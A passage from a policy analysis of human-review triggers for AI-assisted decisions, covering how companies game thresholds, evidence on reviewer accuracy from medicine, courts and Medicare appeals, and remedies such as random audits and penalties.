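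Uber lost because it couldn't produce evidence, so its loss doesn't prove that its staff did nothing. A company with thorough reviews and poor records would have lost in the same way. TaxiPoint reported that Uber was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review".

In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain its automated decisions, including scores that estimate how likely a driver is to commit fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, one interview meant that neither the ban nor the right to an explanation covered the fourth Uber driver. A company can therefore avoid both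 by adding a person, and a driver who suspects that the person did nothing has less information to prove it.

Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal. The company maintains that it never closed accounts permanently without human review and that it has since changed its practices, according to NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million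 Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems*.

Much of the regulator's case concerned temporary suspensions, which Uber's defence may not address even if it is true. A driver suspended for three weeks loses three weeks of income, even if a person later reviews the case and lifts the suspension.

### Bunching in public contracts and welfare scores

Gaming is easier to measure when a rule uses a number and someone records the number for every case. Suppose a city must hold an open tender for any contract worth $100,000 or more. Researchers sort the contracts into narrow bands by value and fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many contracts each band would contain without the rule. For the bands just below the threshold,

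excess = actual contracts − contracts predicted by the curve.

If the curve predicts 200 contracts between $90,000 and $100,000 and the city signed 290, the excess is 90. If it also predicts 190 in the next band up and the city signed only 110, 80 are missing there, which suggests that officials moved most of the 90 down from above the line. Researchers repeat the calculation for years before the rule, or at amounts where no rule applies, because people like round numbers and budgets often stop at them, which can also produce an excess. The excess here is about 31% of the contracts in the lower band (90 ÷ 290), but the method can't identify which contracts officials adjusted.

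Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite when a contract's expected value was below certain limits. After the reform, contracts clustered just below the new limits, and the chance that a contract went to a firm whose owners could remain anonymous roughly tripled. The second finding matters more because it suggests that officials used the freedom to favour particular firms, not only to avoid paperwork.

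*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines a score cut-off that is even closer to an AI trigger. Colombia gave each household a poverty score and offered benefits to those below a cut-off. The scores were spread smoothly for several years, until a sharp break appeared at the cut-off around the time local officials received the formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were close. The gaming mostly helped households get benefits, but the officials who entered the data could steer a score once they knew how it worked, and a deployer that runs its own model knows this from the start.

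These studies don't provide a rate that applies to AI. A contract has a price that an auditor can look up, and officials who lower it give up part of the budget. A company gives up nothing by describing a ranking tool as an organising tool, so gaming could be more common with AI. But a company that mislabels a tool risks a large fine in Europe, which most of the Czech officials did not face.

### Split deposits and the problem of intent

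American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Since 1986, federal law has made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the person knew that splitting was illegal. This was so hard to show that Congress removed the requirement within the year.

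Removing it made enforcement easier but also led to investigations of many people with nothing to hide. In a 2017 review of 278 investigations, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. One grocer in Michigan had kept deposits under $10,000 because the shop's insurance covered cash only up to that amount. A 2019 law limited such seizures by the tax authority to money from illegal sources or deposits meant to hide another crime.

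Here the state had exact amounts, dates and names, but still couldn't reliably infer a motive from a run of deposits just below the line. Evidence of motive for AI-assisted decisions is usually worse. An employer that gave the interview 60% of the weight may believe that interviews matter more. Brooklyn prosecutors reduced charges to avoid juries, but the judge in *People v. Byrd* knew this only because they had an open policy of doing so, and few companies would put such a policy in writing.

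### How common is it?

Gaming is probably common where review is expensive, the deployer does its own measuring and nobody checks. This is an inference from the Czech and Colombian studies and the incentives, not a measurement. The court and press cases don't show how often gaming happens. Journalists, plaintiffs and investigators looked where they already suspected a problem, so their cases are worse than average. They also found only what leaked or what a court or committee could compel, so they must have missed many others.

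Of the cases here, only the Dutch findings against Uber include both automated decisions about people and a ruling that human involvement was inadequate, and Uber is contesting the fine. Cigna's reviews were perfunctory but apparently involved no AI, and the role of AI at UnitedHealth is still disputed. New York's employers may have gamed the definition, or they may not have used covered tools.

The most basic missing figure is the number of AI-assisted decisions that fall below each trigger. New York City can't supply it even for its own agencies, which report their own AI tools. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state audit had criticised the city for relying on this self-reporting, though the city says its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Regulators also lack records of how long reviewers spent on each case, how often they disagreed with the software,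 and any earlier versions of a risk rating.

Since March 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to post their approval and denial rates each year, but only as totals across all services. Under those rules, UnitedHealthcare would have reported a 2022 denial rate of 7.6%, without showing that the rate for care after a hospital stay was 22.7%. Canada's published impact assessments are better suited to testing whether scores bunch just below a threshold, since each contains a score that researchers can compare with the 50% line. But departments have published too few assessments for researchers to distinguish a cluster at 48% or 49% from chance.

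## Does human review catch the errors it is triggered for?

Human review catches some of the errors it is triggered for, but fewer than rule-makers assume, and reviewers also change some of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Whether review helps depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong in the reviewed cases and whether the reviewer has knowledge the AI lacks.

### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

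*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that people usually can't provide the protection that any of these policies promise.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little, because officials already make the final decision in most government uses, and adding a token reviewer is enough to avoid the restrictions. Giving officials discretion doesn't help much either, since people often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were right.

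The policies that call for "meaningful" input don't define it, but they imply that a reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works and weighs other information. Green cites evidence against relying on any of the three. Judges often overrule risk scores in ways that make decisions worse. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. *Automation bias*, the tendency to defer to automated advice, persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

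The findings in his survey are mixed. Staff at a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, overrode many of the errors their screening tool made. Most of the research also predates today's language models, so more recent experiments are a better guide to what reviewers do now.

### Physicians who checked an AI's answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 test questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

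That is a clear gain over physicians working alone. But a review trigger applies after the AI has produced an answer, so the result should be compared with the AI's answer. The counts in the paper allow this comparison.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

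The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians' final answers were about five percentage points less accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers. They avoided 31 of its 92 errors but answered wrongly in 67 cases where it was right. They had known the correct answer to 48 of the questions it got wrong, but gave up 17 of those answers after seeing the AI's wrong answer.

When physicians thought that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. All of them had written down an answer before seeing the AI's, a precaution that Green lists as promising. Reviewers who see the AI's proposal first may well defer more.

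These are small numbers. The researchers also didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Some of the test questions may have been in the AI's training data. The same kind of model got only 62% right on open-ended questions from newer case reports, though the different format makes the scores hard to compare. A physician in a clinic can also examine the patient, which no one could do here.

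In a pathology trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of observations. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up 35% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted with a wrong one. The pathology figure is lower partly because it is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and deferring to it did no harm. Counted the same way, the dermatology figure is 3%. The pathologists still did better, so deference isn't equally strong everywhere.

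### Does a person improve on the AI?

People can still miss the AI's errors in difficult cases routed to them if they also see its output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the routing worked well. Help based on the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

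*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models. In one, access to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not outperform the model alone. In the third, from 2026, using AI as either a first or a second opinion improved doctors' diagnoses, but again they did not outperform the AI alone.

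The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what reviewers do. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

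### Judges who overrule the score

American judges seem to rely too little on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these scores in criminal courts and found no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They made about as many errors as judges who saw no score, both in releasing people who went on to reoffend and in restricting people who would not have.

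A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If courts had previously jailed 40% of defendants, the first ratio would mean they jailed about 30% with the scores. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight.

One study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. They seemed to consider relevant facts missing from the score, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. According to Green's survey, judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An override is therefore useful only if it is based on relevant information that the score lacks, and many judges use irrelevant information.

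Judges may defer less than the dermatologists did because a risk score comes without sources or an argument. They also see the defendant, and may have to answer publicly for a release that goes wrong. Whatever the reason, a deployer has to measure how much its reviewers defer, because it can't assume they will defer too much or too little.

### What appeals reveal about errors

When people get a review only if they ask for one, most errors never reach a reviewer. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, although they don't separate AI-assisted denials from others. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.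 Appeals changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of all denials, and 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

The rates differ widely by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures from two reports by the US health department's inspector general.

| Care after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
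|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of the requests for skilled nursing, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Insurers overturned 97% of its denials when patients appealed.

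The error rate among the uncontested nursing denials was probably below 95%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If every reversal corrected an error, between 17% and 95% of all the denials were wrong. The low figure (18% appealed × 95% reversed) assumes that nobody else had a case, and the high figure assumes that the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases. The appeal figures alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

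A reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents. An insurer may also reverse its decision to avoid the next stage, an independent review, because losing there hurts the plan's quality rating.

A random sample avoids the selection problem. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) used a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. Doctors and coding experts reviewed them and estimated that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019, so treating that rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated it about sixfold.

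Yet in the same sample, review on request corrected few wrongful denials. Within three months, insurers had reversed only about a quarter of them, mostly after appeals (3% of all denials, out of the 13% that were wrongful). The other three quarters were still denied. The sample is small and seven years old, but no newer estimate of this kind covers all types of care.

The appeals seem to have worked well, since insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone had appealed. An appeal often brings new documents and someone who argues that the first answer was wrong, while a reviewer who checks a case because of a trigger may have only the original file and the AI's proposal. But appeals take time, and an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

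### Should a person decide when the AI is better?

The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that requiring a human where the stakes are highest can make the most important decisions worse, if the AI is better at them. A simple condition shows when she is right. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, r the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its correct decisions that reviewers spoil. Review makes decisions more accurate if

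e × r > (1 − e) × w.

The dermatologists introduced more errors than they avoided. They avoided 34% of the AI's errors and spoiled only 10% of its correct answers, but the AI gave seven correct answers for every wrong one. The earlier cost formulas assumed that reviewers never spoil a correct answer, so they make review look better than it is. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers correct half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions.

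Lobel's argument counts most against triggers based on severity, because high stakes don't make the AI more likely to be wrong. A good routing score does select cases where errors are more likely. In the experiment with 122 low-confidence items, the model got 62% wrong. Reviewers would have lowered that error rate even if they had corrected only four in ten errors and changed six in ten correct answers to wrong ones.

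The condition also counts every error equally, which isn't always fair. When a clinician reviews an insurer's denials, for example, wrongly upholding one hurts the patient far more than wrongly overturning one. Lobel's argument is stronger for a diagnosis, where a wrong change hurts the patient the review was meant to protect.

Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision go beyond accuracy. Huq disputes the claim that only a human decision respects a person's dignity, because an official who hurries through a case or dislikes the applicant can be more humiliating than software. The law professor Cary Coglianese, who describes this argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, largely agrees and adds that some people wait years for a human decision. Both allow for exceptions, such as decisions that involve fundamental value choices.

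Defenders of human review answer that correcting errors is only part of its purpose. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person in the process can also justify a decision, take responsibility for it, treat the applicant with respect or slow things down. Experiments that count correct answers don't measure these functions.

Human review can shift blame for an AI system's errors onto the reviewers, which weakens the argument that review ensures responsibility. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although the investigators' superiors had chosen the system and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

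The right to contest a decision has better support, since the Medicare appeals corrected mistakes. It requires only someone who will listen to new facts and can act on them, not a person to check every decision. Human review can also help in unusual cases, such as when a claimant's income doubled for one month because an employer paid late. A caseworker can understand that at once, but the software may have no field for it. The claimant is likely to know that the case is unusual, so a right to request review suits such cases better than a severity trigger, provided the claimant uses it.

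### Can a reviewer rescue a bad tool?

On the gatekeeping view, the important decision is whether to use a tool at all. If the tool predicts better than people do, letting them override it makes the results worse. If it predicts worse, the agency should stop using it rather than ask staff to spot its mistakes one by one. Green makes a similar argument, and thinks human review makes matters worse by giving officials false confidence in bad tools.

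He illustrates the confusion with *Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. But there is no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

However, a tool can be better than people overall and still worse on some cases, so the either-or is too simple. In the dermatology experiment, at least one of the AI and the unaided physician was right in 692 of 736 decisions (94%). Someone who always knew which to believe would have done much better than either. Nobody in the experiment came close to that, so the 94% shows only what review could achieve.

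The gatekeeping view is clearly right about some flaws. Suppose a sentencing score counts parental divorce against defendants. A judge who distrusts the score and gives it half the usual weight still punishes them for the divorce, only less. The remedy is to remove parental divorce from the score or stop using the score.

Green's own proposal is what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts a tool for important decisions, it would have to publish a report that justifies it. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the role of the tool would depend on how much judgement the decision needs and how well the tool has done in rigorous tests:

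- If the decision follows fixed rules and the tool is reliable, software can make most of the decisions.
- If the decision needs judgement and the tool is unreliable, only people should decide.
- In mixed cases, people should decide, with the tool's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to test the tool and its reviewers together, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with its own staff. After adopting the tool, it would monitor how staff use it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could adopt the tool. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

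This procedure responds to the evidence better than requiring another sign-off would, because the agency would have to show that its reviewers help. But laboratory tests can't fully predict how staff will review cases when they have a backlog. Green would also apply the procedure only to applications whose stakes are above some high threshold, so agencies would again have a reason to rate their tools as low-stakes.

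### What a reviewer needs

Regulators have become more specific about reviewers since Green's survey. Colorado's draft standards for review on request called for an independent, trained reviewer who doesn't use the AI. Excluding the AI addresses deference most directly, since a reviewer who never sees its answer can't copy it. California's test of human involvement requires the reviewer to analyse the AI's output, as the dermatologists were doing when they gave up correct answers.

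The EDPS's 2025 paper requires that the reviewer can intervene, has the relevant information, is free to overrule the system and has the right intentions. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on human intervention also covers the design of the software, the work process and the management. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and that staff who overrule it not be penalised for working more slowly. The other conditions mean little if reviewers lack time, as when Cigna doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial.

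The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Authority is necessary but not enough, since judges have plenty of it and the scores still didn't improve their decisions. Training reduces deference to the AI but doesn't eliminate it. More information can help or mislead reviewers, as the AI's sources did in dermatology. Forming a judgement without the AI's answer has the best support, but it takes the most work.

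None of these standards specifies how many errors a reviewer has to catch. A deployer could measure how many its reviewers do catch by testing them on old cases whose correct outcome it knows. Suppose an agency gives reviewers 200 typical files with the software's proposals, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewers correct 8 of those but wrongly change 9 of the 180 correct ones. The agency ends up with 21 errors instead of 20, even if the reviewers had the authority, training and time that the rules require.

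## How can a trigger be made harder to game?

Tighter definitions of what triggers review prevent some kinds of gaming, but a deployer can then look for cases that the new definition misses. Random audits are harder to evade because the deployer doesn't know in advance which cases an auditor will check. They deter gaming only if the auditors examine the cases properly and the penalty outweighs what the deployer saves by avoiding review.

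### Defining outcomes by their effect

Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome covers any decision that materially reduces what a person gets, whatever the deployer calls it. A benefits agency under such a rule couldn't avoid review by renaming denials as $10 awards. It could still avoid review by using a pre-check to turn people away before they apply, because they would not receive a decision.

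Files that a deployer closes for missing documents are harder to classify. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer that dropped an applicant over incomplete information would have to tell the applicant and list what was missing. AFSA, a lenders' association, asked the department in its comment letter, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), to treat such cases as routine intake, since software predicts nothing when it detects a blank income field. That is reasonable for a blank field, but a general exemption for incomplete files would let an agency keep asking for payslips until claimants gave up. A safer exemption would apply only when the deployer requires the missing document from everyone and doesn't already have it.

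A broad definition may also lead deployers to treat people more harshly. AFSA argues that banks typically use models to send fewer overdue accounts to debt collectors. If every referral by a model required a notice and a possible review, a bank could avoid both by dropping the model and referring every account as soon as it was overdue. AFSA gave no figures, and a bank that did this would lose whatever the model saves it.

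### Adding decisions up and joining triggers

Counting linked decisions together directly counters splitting. Suppose the warehouse rule, which required a review of any cut of four or more hours, applied to a worker's total cuts over any 12 months. A second three-hour cut in that period would bring the total to six and trigger a review. An employer could then make only one three-hour cut a year without review, so eliminating a 30-hour week this way would take about ten years instead of ten weeks.

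The employer would have to keep a running total for each worker, and some ordinary seasonal changes would trigger reviews unless the rule subtracted hours the employer later restored. Splitting a decision among several tools or companies could still avoid review if each kept its own count. Colorado's Act has no rule for adding decisions up.

Another defence is to combine several triggers so that any one of them is enough to require a review. Colorado does the opposite, giving an applicant a review only if the decision concerns a listed subject, the AI materially influenced it, the outcome was adverse, the applicant asks, and a review is commercially reasonable. A deployer that gets around any one of these conditions does not have to provide a review.

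A second trigger helps more when it covers more of the cases that the first is meant to catch. Suppose the agency with 10,000 claims reviews all 2,000 denials and the 1,000 claims about which its software is least certain, of which 300 are denials. Reviewers then read 2,700 files and spend 1,350 hours instead of 1,000. If the agency renames 800 denials as tiny awards, the second trigger still covers about 120 of them, assuming an even spread, and the other 680 go unreviewed. The extra 350 hours may be worth spending to catch other errors, but they catch few of the renamed denials.

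### Making the deployer prove its case

If the law presumes that the AI mattered to the decision, a deployer without evidence to the contrary loses, as Uber did in Amsterdam. This helps counter token reviewers and misleading labels, because the applicant no longer has to show what happened inside the company. However, careful companies with poor records can also lose.

The strength of this defence depends on what evidence can rebut the presumption. AFSA noted that in the August proposals any one item on Standard 1's open-ended list might be enough, while Standard 2 seemed to require all four of its items. The law blog Byte Back (2026) argued that Standard 2 would be easier to satisfy, given how companies work today. Both can be right, because many companies could show that a manager with authority read other material, but few have a record of the manager's judgement from before they saw the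 score.

AFSA also asked the department to accept fixed, documented rules as rebuttal, including a minimum credit score. A minimum income is a human decision that software applies, but a credit score is produced by a model. Under AFSA's wording, the letting agency that rejects every tenant whom its model scores below 40 might escape the law by documenting its cut-off.

SIFMA asked for an exemption for software that selects cases for human review. The exemption is harmless if the reviewer examines the file afresh. But a reviewer who knows that the software singled out an applicant has already been warned about that person, so the exemption would need to depend on what the reviewer saw.

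When a company uses a vendor, each can say that the other made the decision. The Colorado Department of Law asked in August who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on its output. AFSA proposed designating one deployer for each decision and requiring the vendor to help it answer requests. That would stop the companies from blaming each other, provided the designated company holds the logs or can demand them.

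### Records and registers

For each review on request, Colorado's August draft required the deployer to keep

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training,
- timestamps,
- the evidence available to the reviewer,
- the reviewer's access to information about the tool, such as its limitations and main factors,
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, and
- a written justification.

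The draft didn't require a record of how long each review took. Each timestamp marks only when a review ended, but a reviewer's pace can be worked out from a day's timestamps. If one reviewer closed 60 files between nine and ten o'clock, the average was a minute each.

These records make rubber-stamping easier to detect, but they cover only the reviews that people request, not how the deployer handled the original decision. A deployer could also have software write the justifications. The draft barred the technology from assisting in the review and required reasons specific to the evidence, so identical paragraphs in hundreds of files would be a warning sign.

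The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that such detailed records could expose companies to lawsuits, but that risk is largely why the records would work. AFSA's request that existing business records be enough is easier to accept, as long as they contain the same facts.

Both associations also rightly criticised the draft's claim that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. A thorough reviewer will often confirm a correct decision, and a company could reverse a few minor cases to make its statistics look good. Testing reviewers on old files with known answers would provide better evidence.

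A public register could fill a gap in record-keeping. The Colorado General Assembly's Act requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but it defines a deployer as someone who uses a covered tool. If a company decides that its tool only organises information, then by its own reading it isn't a deployer and has no duty under the Act to keep the records that would show whether it was right.

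Companies could have to register any exemption they claim, naming the tool and explaining why they think the law doesn't apply. With such a register, researchers in New York could have distinguished employers that claimed an exemption from employers that used no tool. Each entry would take little time to write. A company could still lie or not register, but an inspector could compare the register with vendors' customer lists.

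### Replacing the sharp line

A sharp threshold makes small rating changes near it valuable. If a deployer rates each case from 0 to 100 for severity and must spend $20 reviewing every case rated 50 or above, lowering a rating from 51 to 49 saves the full $20.

The rule could instead make the chance of review equal to the rating, so a case rated 51 would have a 51% chance. The same two-point change would then save 2% of $20, or 40 cents, on average. If ratings are spread evenly, the total number of reviews would stay about the same.

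This removes most of the reason to lower a rating by a few points, but lowering one from 90 to 10 would still save the deployer $16 on average. Auditors would also lose a useful sign of gaming, because cases would no longer cluster just below a threshold. And a person facing eviction in a case rated 90 would have a one-in-ten chance of getting no review, which few people would accept. Reviewing every case rated 80 or above would fix that, and lowering a rating from 80 to just below it would save the deployer only about $4 on average.

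Colorado's commercial reasonableness test also avoids a sharp line by varying the depth of review with the case, but it makes the deployer's obligations harder for either side to predict.

### Germany's random selection rule

German tax law has required random selection since 2017. LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021), an unofficial English text of the Fiscal Code, includes section 88(5), which lets tax authorities use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need checking. At a minimum,

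- officials must comprehensively review "a sufficient number of cases" selected at random,
- officials must review the cases that the system flags,
- officials must be able to select cases themselves, and
- the authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

As *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains, the law allows fully automated tax procedures. If the system finds nothing to check, the taxpayer can receive a tax assessment without an official reading the return. Cases picked at random for human review are therefore the main way to find out what the system misses.

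The law sets no percentage. Rhineland-Palatinate used 3% and reduced this to 2%, the same as other states, from the 2018 tax year, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the state audit office. The state's tax offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% would be about 26,000.

The auditors examined 488 assessments from the random selection and found faulty handling in 293, or 60%. Officials had checked these cases no more widely or deeply than ordinary ones, in which they only work through the system's prompts. They made further inquiries in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they skipped simple checks, such as finding out how far the taxpayer lived from work. On balance, the errors left the tax more than €175,000 too low.

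This also weakened the system's quality control. The working groups that adjust the risk rules rely mostly on data from the random cases. If officials overlook the same errors as the software, the software looks more accurate than it is.

The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them, and that they had since corrected returns more often. But audit offices in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems. In Bavaria the problems persisted, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), by the state's audit office, the ORH. Bavaria's finance ministry had decided against special quality-assurance teams, saying there was no evidence from other states that they helped. The ORH pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so there could hardly be evidence from several states.

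Random audits can therefore turn into rubber-stamping too, perhaps because an official who opens a random file has no particular reason to expect an error. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz wanted officials to ignore minimum amounts, ask for receipts and record their reasoning, and supervisors to sign off on the random cases.

### Who should draw the sample?

In the German system, the tax office has an interest in catching taxpayers who game the rules, whereas a deployer that audited its own AI-assisted decisions would be looking for its own violations. A regulator or outside auditor should therefore pick the files to audit, after the deployer has handed over a numbered list of all its cases.

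The list an audit samples from matters as much as how the sample is drawn. If the list contains only formal decisions, the audit misses everyone whom a pre-check turned away or whose file the deployer closed as withdrawn. Listing people from their first contact prevents deployers from avoiding review this way, which defeats every other trigger, but it requires them to keep data on people who never applied.

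An audit also comes too late to help the person affected unless someone can still change the decision. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) describes how a tax office that can't yet audit a return may issue the assessment with a "review proviso" and amend it later. A benefits agency could similarly keep its awards open to correction, ideally only in the claimant's favour so that nobody has to fear repaying money already spent.

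### When does gaming stop paying?

Let s be what a deployer saves by gaming one case, p the chance that the authorities detect it and F the penalty. The expected gain from gaming is s − p × F, so gaming doesn't pay if

p × F > s, or equivalently p > s ÷ F.

The National Law Review reports a civil penalty of $500 per violation for California's SB 947. If skipping a review saves $20, the chance of detection must exceed 4% (20 ÷ 500) for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. The table varies both dollar amounts. The federal bill in the third row would let workers sue over automated decisions by their employers, but it is unlikely to advance, according to the Review.

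| Saving per case | Penalty per violation | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20, a short review | $500, as in SB 947 | Over 4% |
| $60, an hour with a personnel file | $500 | Over 12% |
| $20, a short review | $20,000, the federal bill's usual maximum | Over 0.1% |
| $11,000, roughly what CVS saved per denial | $500 | Not even 100% is enough |

The last row combines an insurer's saving with a penalty from employment law, so it doesn't describe an actual rule. But it shows that penalties based on the cost of a review can't deter a deployer that profits from the outcome itself.

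A 2% random audit may deter gaming even if detection must exceed 4%, depending on what happens after an auditor finds the first violation. Suppose an employer dismisses 1,000 people on its software's advice and skips the required review for 100 of them, which saves $2,000. An auditor opens 20 files at random. If the employer pays only for the violations in those files, it can expect about two penalties, or $1,000, which is less than it saved.

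If one discovery leads the auditor to check all 1,000 files, the employer faces 100 penalties, or $50,000. The chance that at least one of the 20 files lacks a review is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

so the expected penalty is about $44,000. Even if auditors overlooked six in ten missing reviews in the first 20 files, the chance of finding one would be 56%. A small audit can therefore deter systematic gaming if the deployer has to keep its records and the regulator may go through all of them.

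The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. Workers can also sue for the civil penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, and a court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, so an employer may have to pay more than $500. But workers can't recover lost wages or damages for distress.

### Colorado's cure period

Colorado's attorney general must notify a company before suing if the office thinks the violation can be cured. The company then has 60 days to cure it. If it does, it pays no penalty, and F falls to the cost of what the company already had to do. Suppose the cure is to carry out the $20 reviews it had skipped. With a 10% chance of detection, the company saves $20 on each case and pays an average of $2 later. Gaming is then profitable at any detection rate below 100%.

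Under the Act, the attorney general needn't offer a cure period to companies that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. Deliberate gaming is a knowing violation, but the office must be able to prove that, and a company that called its ranking tool an organiser can say it misread the definition. Repetition is easier to prove, so a cautious company could game the threshold until its first notice and then stop. The cure provisions expire on 1 January 2030.

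There is a good argument for leniency at the start, because some companies will make honest mistakes. AFSA warned in September that companies might have two months or less to prepare once the department had settled the rules, and asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. A law could limit the cure period to companies that had entered their reading of the rules in a public register, so that a company could not hide its reading and still get time to correct violations.

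The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue, so detection depends on the attorney general. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature appropriated $46,190 and assumed 0.4 of an extra staff post, or about 680 hours. If inspecting one company took 40 hours, those hours would cover 17 companies. The department has other staff, so the real number could be higher, but it is unlikely to reach 4% of the employers, lenders and landlords that use such tools.

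Allowing private lawsuits would give many more people a way to expose gaming, since each rejected applicant could sue. It would also lead to weak claims, because applicants rarely know whether anyone opened their file. People can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, where compliance with the Act is no defence. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies failed to use them.

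### What about small firms and floods of requests?

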